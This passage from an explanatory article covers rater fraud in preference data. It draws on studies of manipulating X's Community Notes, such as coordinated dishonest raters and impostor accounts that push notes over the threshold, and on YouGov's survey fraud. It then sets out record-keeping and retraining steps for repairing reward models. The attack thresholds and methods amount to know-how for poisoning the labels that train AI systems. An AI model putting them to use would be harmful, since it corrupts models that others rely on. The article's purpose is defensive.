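Community Notes filters out raters whose ratings match the algorithm's verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter generally worked while fewer than about 10% of raters were dishonest. At about 12%, the dishonest raters had shifted the verdicts towards their own ratings, so the filter no longer flagged them. A check that compares raters with their group's average has the same weakness.

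Truong and colleagues also simulated raters who tried to suppress helpful notes from only one side of the scale. The targeted notes began to do worse than the others when about 5% of raters took part. At about 20%, the algorithm suppressed every helpful note on that side, while notes on the other side were almost unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

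The filter did particularly badly here. Even when it caught many of the coordinated raters, most of the people it removed were honest. Switching it off hardly changed the results, so developers have good reason to run their own contamination tests with and without each defence.

### How far the simulation applies

These percentages are not safe limits for a reward model. The ratings were simulated, and the dishonest raters knew each note's true helpfulness, which real attackers would have to guess. The 12% figure also comes from a single simulated dataset for each combination of settings.

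Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes under the most favourable of the realistic settings. In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters judged all 2,000 notes, it missed 1.3%. Missing ratings probably explain much of the difference, although the smaller test also used less varied notes. The average rater in the larger datasets judged only about 170 of 20,000 notes. Preference datasets have similar gaps, so a developer should measure how well its clean model predicts the group's choices before blaming impostors for the errors.

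The researchers also chose the dishonest raters at random from the whole pool. In the main example, 12% of 1,000 raters would be 120 people, but just three impostors in the scarce group would hold 23% of its weight. The simulation doesn't show what happens when dishonest raters concentrate in one small group, so a developer has to test that on its own data.

Planted raters who follow a fixed rule also won't show how real raters would adapt to a new check. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared contributors' behaviour before and after X replaced a majority vote with the current algorithm in 2022. Contributors became less clearly divided into two camps, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. One possible reason is that contributors earn the right to write notes by agreeing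 with the eventual verdict, and rejecting a note for an obvious flaw is easier than checking its sources. Other changes on the platform could also explain the results.

Columbia Journalism Review describes an organised attempt to influence the ratings, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts on X. The note lost its helpful status after about a day, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the appeal caused it. Researchers found at least twenty other appeals by that channel and a second one.

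### What X has changed

The closest thing to a reply from X is *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and on the Community Notes team. It mentions the simulation only briefly, as concurrent work, but confirms that the core algorithm can be manipulated. The researchers studied accounts that build up rating histories typical of different viewpoints and then all support the same note. These accounts are impostors, much like raters who claim a false identity, except that they establish it through their ratings.

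Using real data, the researchers calculated that fewer than ten such ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes over the publication threshold. X has since added a check that recalculates each note's score using only the ratings X requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note. An attacker who can't choose which notes to rate needs far more accounts. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many.

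A developer whose raters can choose their tasks could similarly compare a reward model trained on all comparisons with one trained only on those it assigned at random. But this wouldn't reveal impostors whose labels are spread evenly through a scarce group's work. If three of 13 apparent members are impostors, a random sample of the group's labels will contain about the same proportion of false ones as the full set.

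X also looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar. Social Media Today quotes X as saying that its algorithm prevents such ratings "from contributing to notes achieving helpful status". Selvam and colleagues add that X may discard the ratings entirely, and that it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Except for discarding ratings, these measures mainly stop bad notes from appearing and offer less protection against the suppression of good notes, which Truong and colleagues simulated.

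### Records that make repair possible

Outsiders can study Community Notes in this detail because X publishes the ratings, pseudonymous rater identifiers and the code. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, reran the algorithm without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters, and 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that had been visible to the public lost that status. Someone with the right records can thus measure precisely the effect of removing particular raters, though the result doesn't show that these ten did anything wrong.

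A developer needs to be able to do the same for any rater it later stops trusting. The table lists the records this requires.

| Record | Use after fraud |
|---|---|
| A stable identifier for each rater, attached to every label | Finding all of a suspect's labels, including those in other projects |
| The weights in each training run, with the code and random seeds | Calculating how much influence the suspect had, and repeating the run |
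| Recruitment source, including any subcontractor | Finding others who came the same way |
| The result of each screening check and the data behind it | Applying newer checks to old raters |
| Which models used which data | Finding every model that needs repair |

The data behind each screening check matters because a result recorded only as "passed" can't be tested again. After the failed churchgoing survey, YouGov said that not all of its newer anti-fraud measures could be applied to the 2024 data, so it couldn't tell what their full impact would have been. It didn't explain why, but a check that depends on device information, for example, can't work if nobody stored that information. The company's first review had found no methodological problems, and the fraud emerged only when other teams reanalysed the data with better tools.

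Storing more data about raters reduces their privacy. To limit the loss, a developer can replace device and payment details with coded values that still reveal duplicates, store those values separately from the labels, and delete them once no model in use depends on the rater's labels.

If a contractor runs the screening, the contract should give the developer access to these records. According to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* (2026), Bible Society delayed publication for three months while its researchers questioned YouGov's data, including the weighting and possible response bias. But it couldn't see the systems that detected ineligible respondents and had to rely on assurances that they were working.

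### Repairing the model

After discovering fraud, the developer should first save read-only copies of the labels, weights, screening records and affected models, and stop new training runs from using the data. If it removes any raters before doing this, it may be unable to measure how much influence the impostors had.

Next, the developer removes the labels of proven impostors and reviews everyone who shares a supplier, device or payment account with them. If the evidence against someone is serious but inconclusive, the developer can temporarily reduce that person's weight. Halving it is a crude compromise, since an impostor keeps half their influence and an honest rater loses half. Deletion tests can show how much the choice of weight matters.

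As with screening, removing impostors without any other correction raises the weight of everyone left in the group, because fewer people share the group's tenth of the total weight. If the group has ten genuine members and four impostors, and the developer catches and removes only three of the impostors, the fourth gains weight along with the genuine members.

| Stage | People in the group | Group's share of all weight | Each person's share | Share held by impostors |
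|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 14 | 10% | 0.71% | 2.9% |
| Three removed, weights recalculated | 11 | 10% | 0.91% | 0.91% |
| Three removed, old weights kept | 11 | 8.0% | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Ten verified replacements added | 21 | 10% | 0.48% | 0.48% |

Removing the three greatly reduces the impostors' combined share, but the one who escaped detection gains influence. Keeping the old weights prevents most of that gain but leaves the group underrepresented. This can be sensible temporarily while the developer recruits replacements, preferably through a different supplier. Some of the new raters should judge comparisons that the removed raters labelled. If verified newcomers often agree with those labels, the impostors may have done little harm on those questions, or the developer may have removed honest people.

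The developer then retrains the reward model and any language model trained on its scores. Retraining should start from a version that predates the false labels, because further training on clean data may only hide the problem, as Sanderson and colleagues found with backdoors. The developer also needs to check models trained on text that an affected model generated.

The developer checks the repair by comparing the old and new models on the group's held-out preferences, on the topics the impostors had labelled and on the text the language model writes. For a baseline, it removes randomly chosen raters with the same total weight as the impostors and retrains, as in a deletion test. An independent source, such as NatCen's figures on churchgoing, is an even better check. A developer rarely has one, so it may need to commission a small set of comparisons from verified members whom it recruits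 separately and never uses for training. It should also repeat the contamination test with planted raters who imitate the real impostors.

Finally, the developer should disclose which models the fraud affected, how much weight the impostors held, what changed after retraining and what it can't determine. Anyone who downloaded the dataset or the reward model needs to know this because they may have used either one to train other systems. In the churchgoing case, YouGov told its client about its concerns in mid-February 2026 and about serious failures in early March, and the public learned of them on 26 March. A developer can withhold how the impostors got in until it has fixed the weakness. X did this with Community Notes, introducing the new check before the researchers published the attack.
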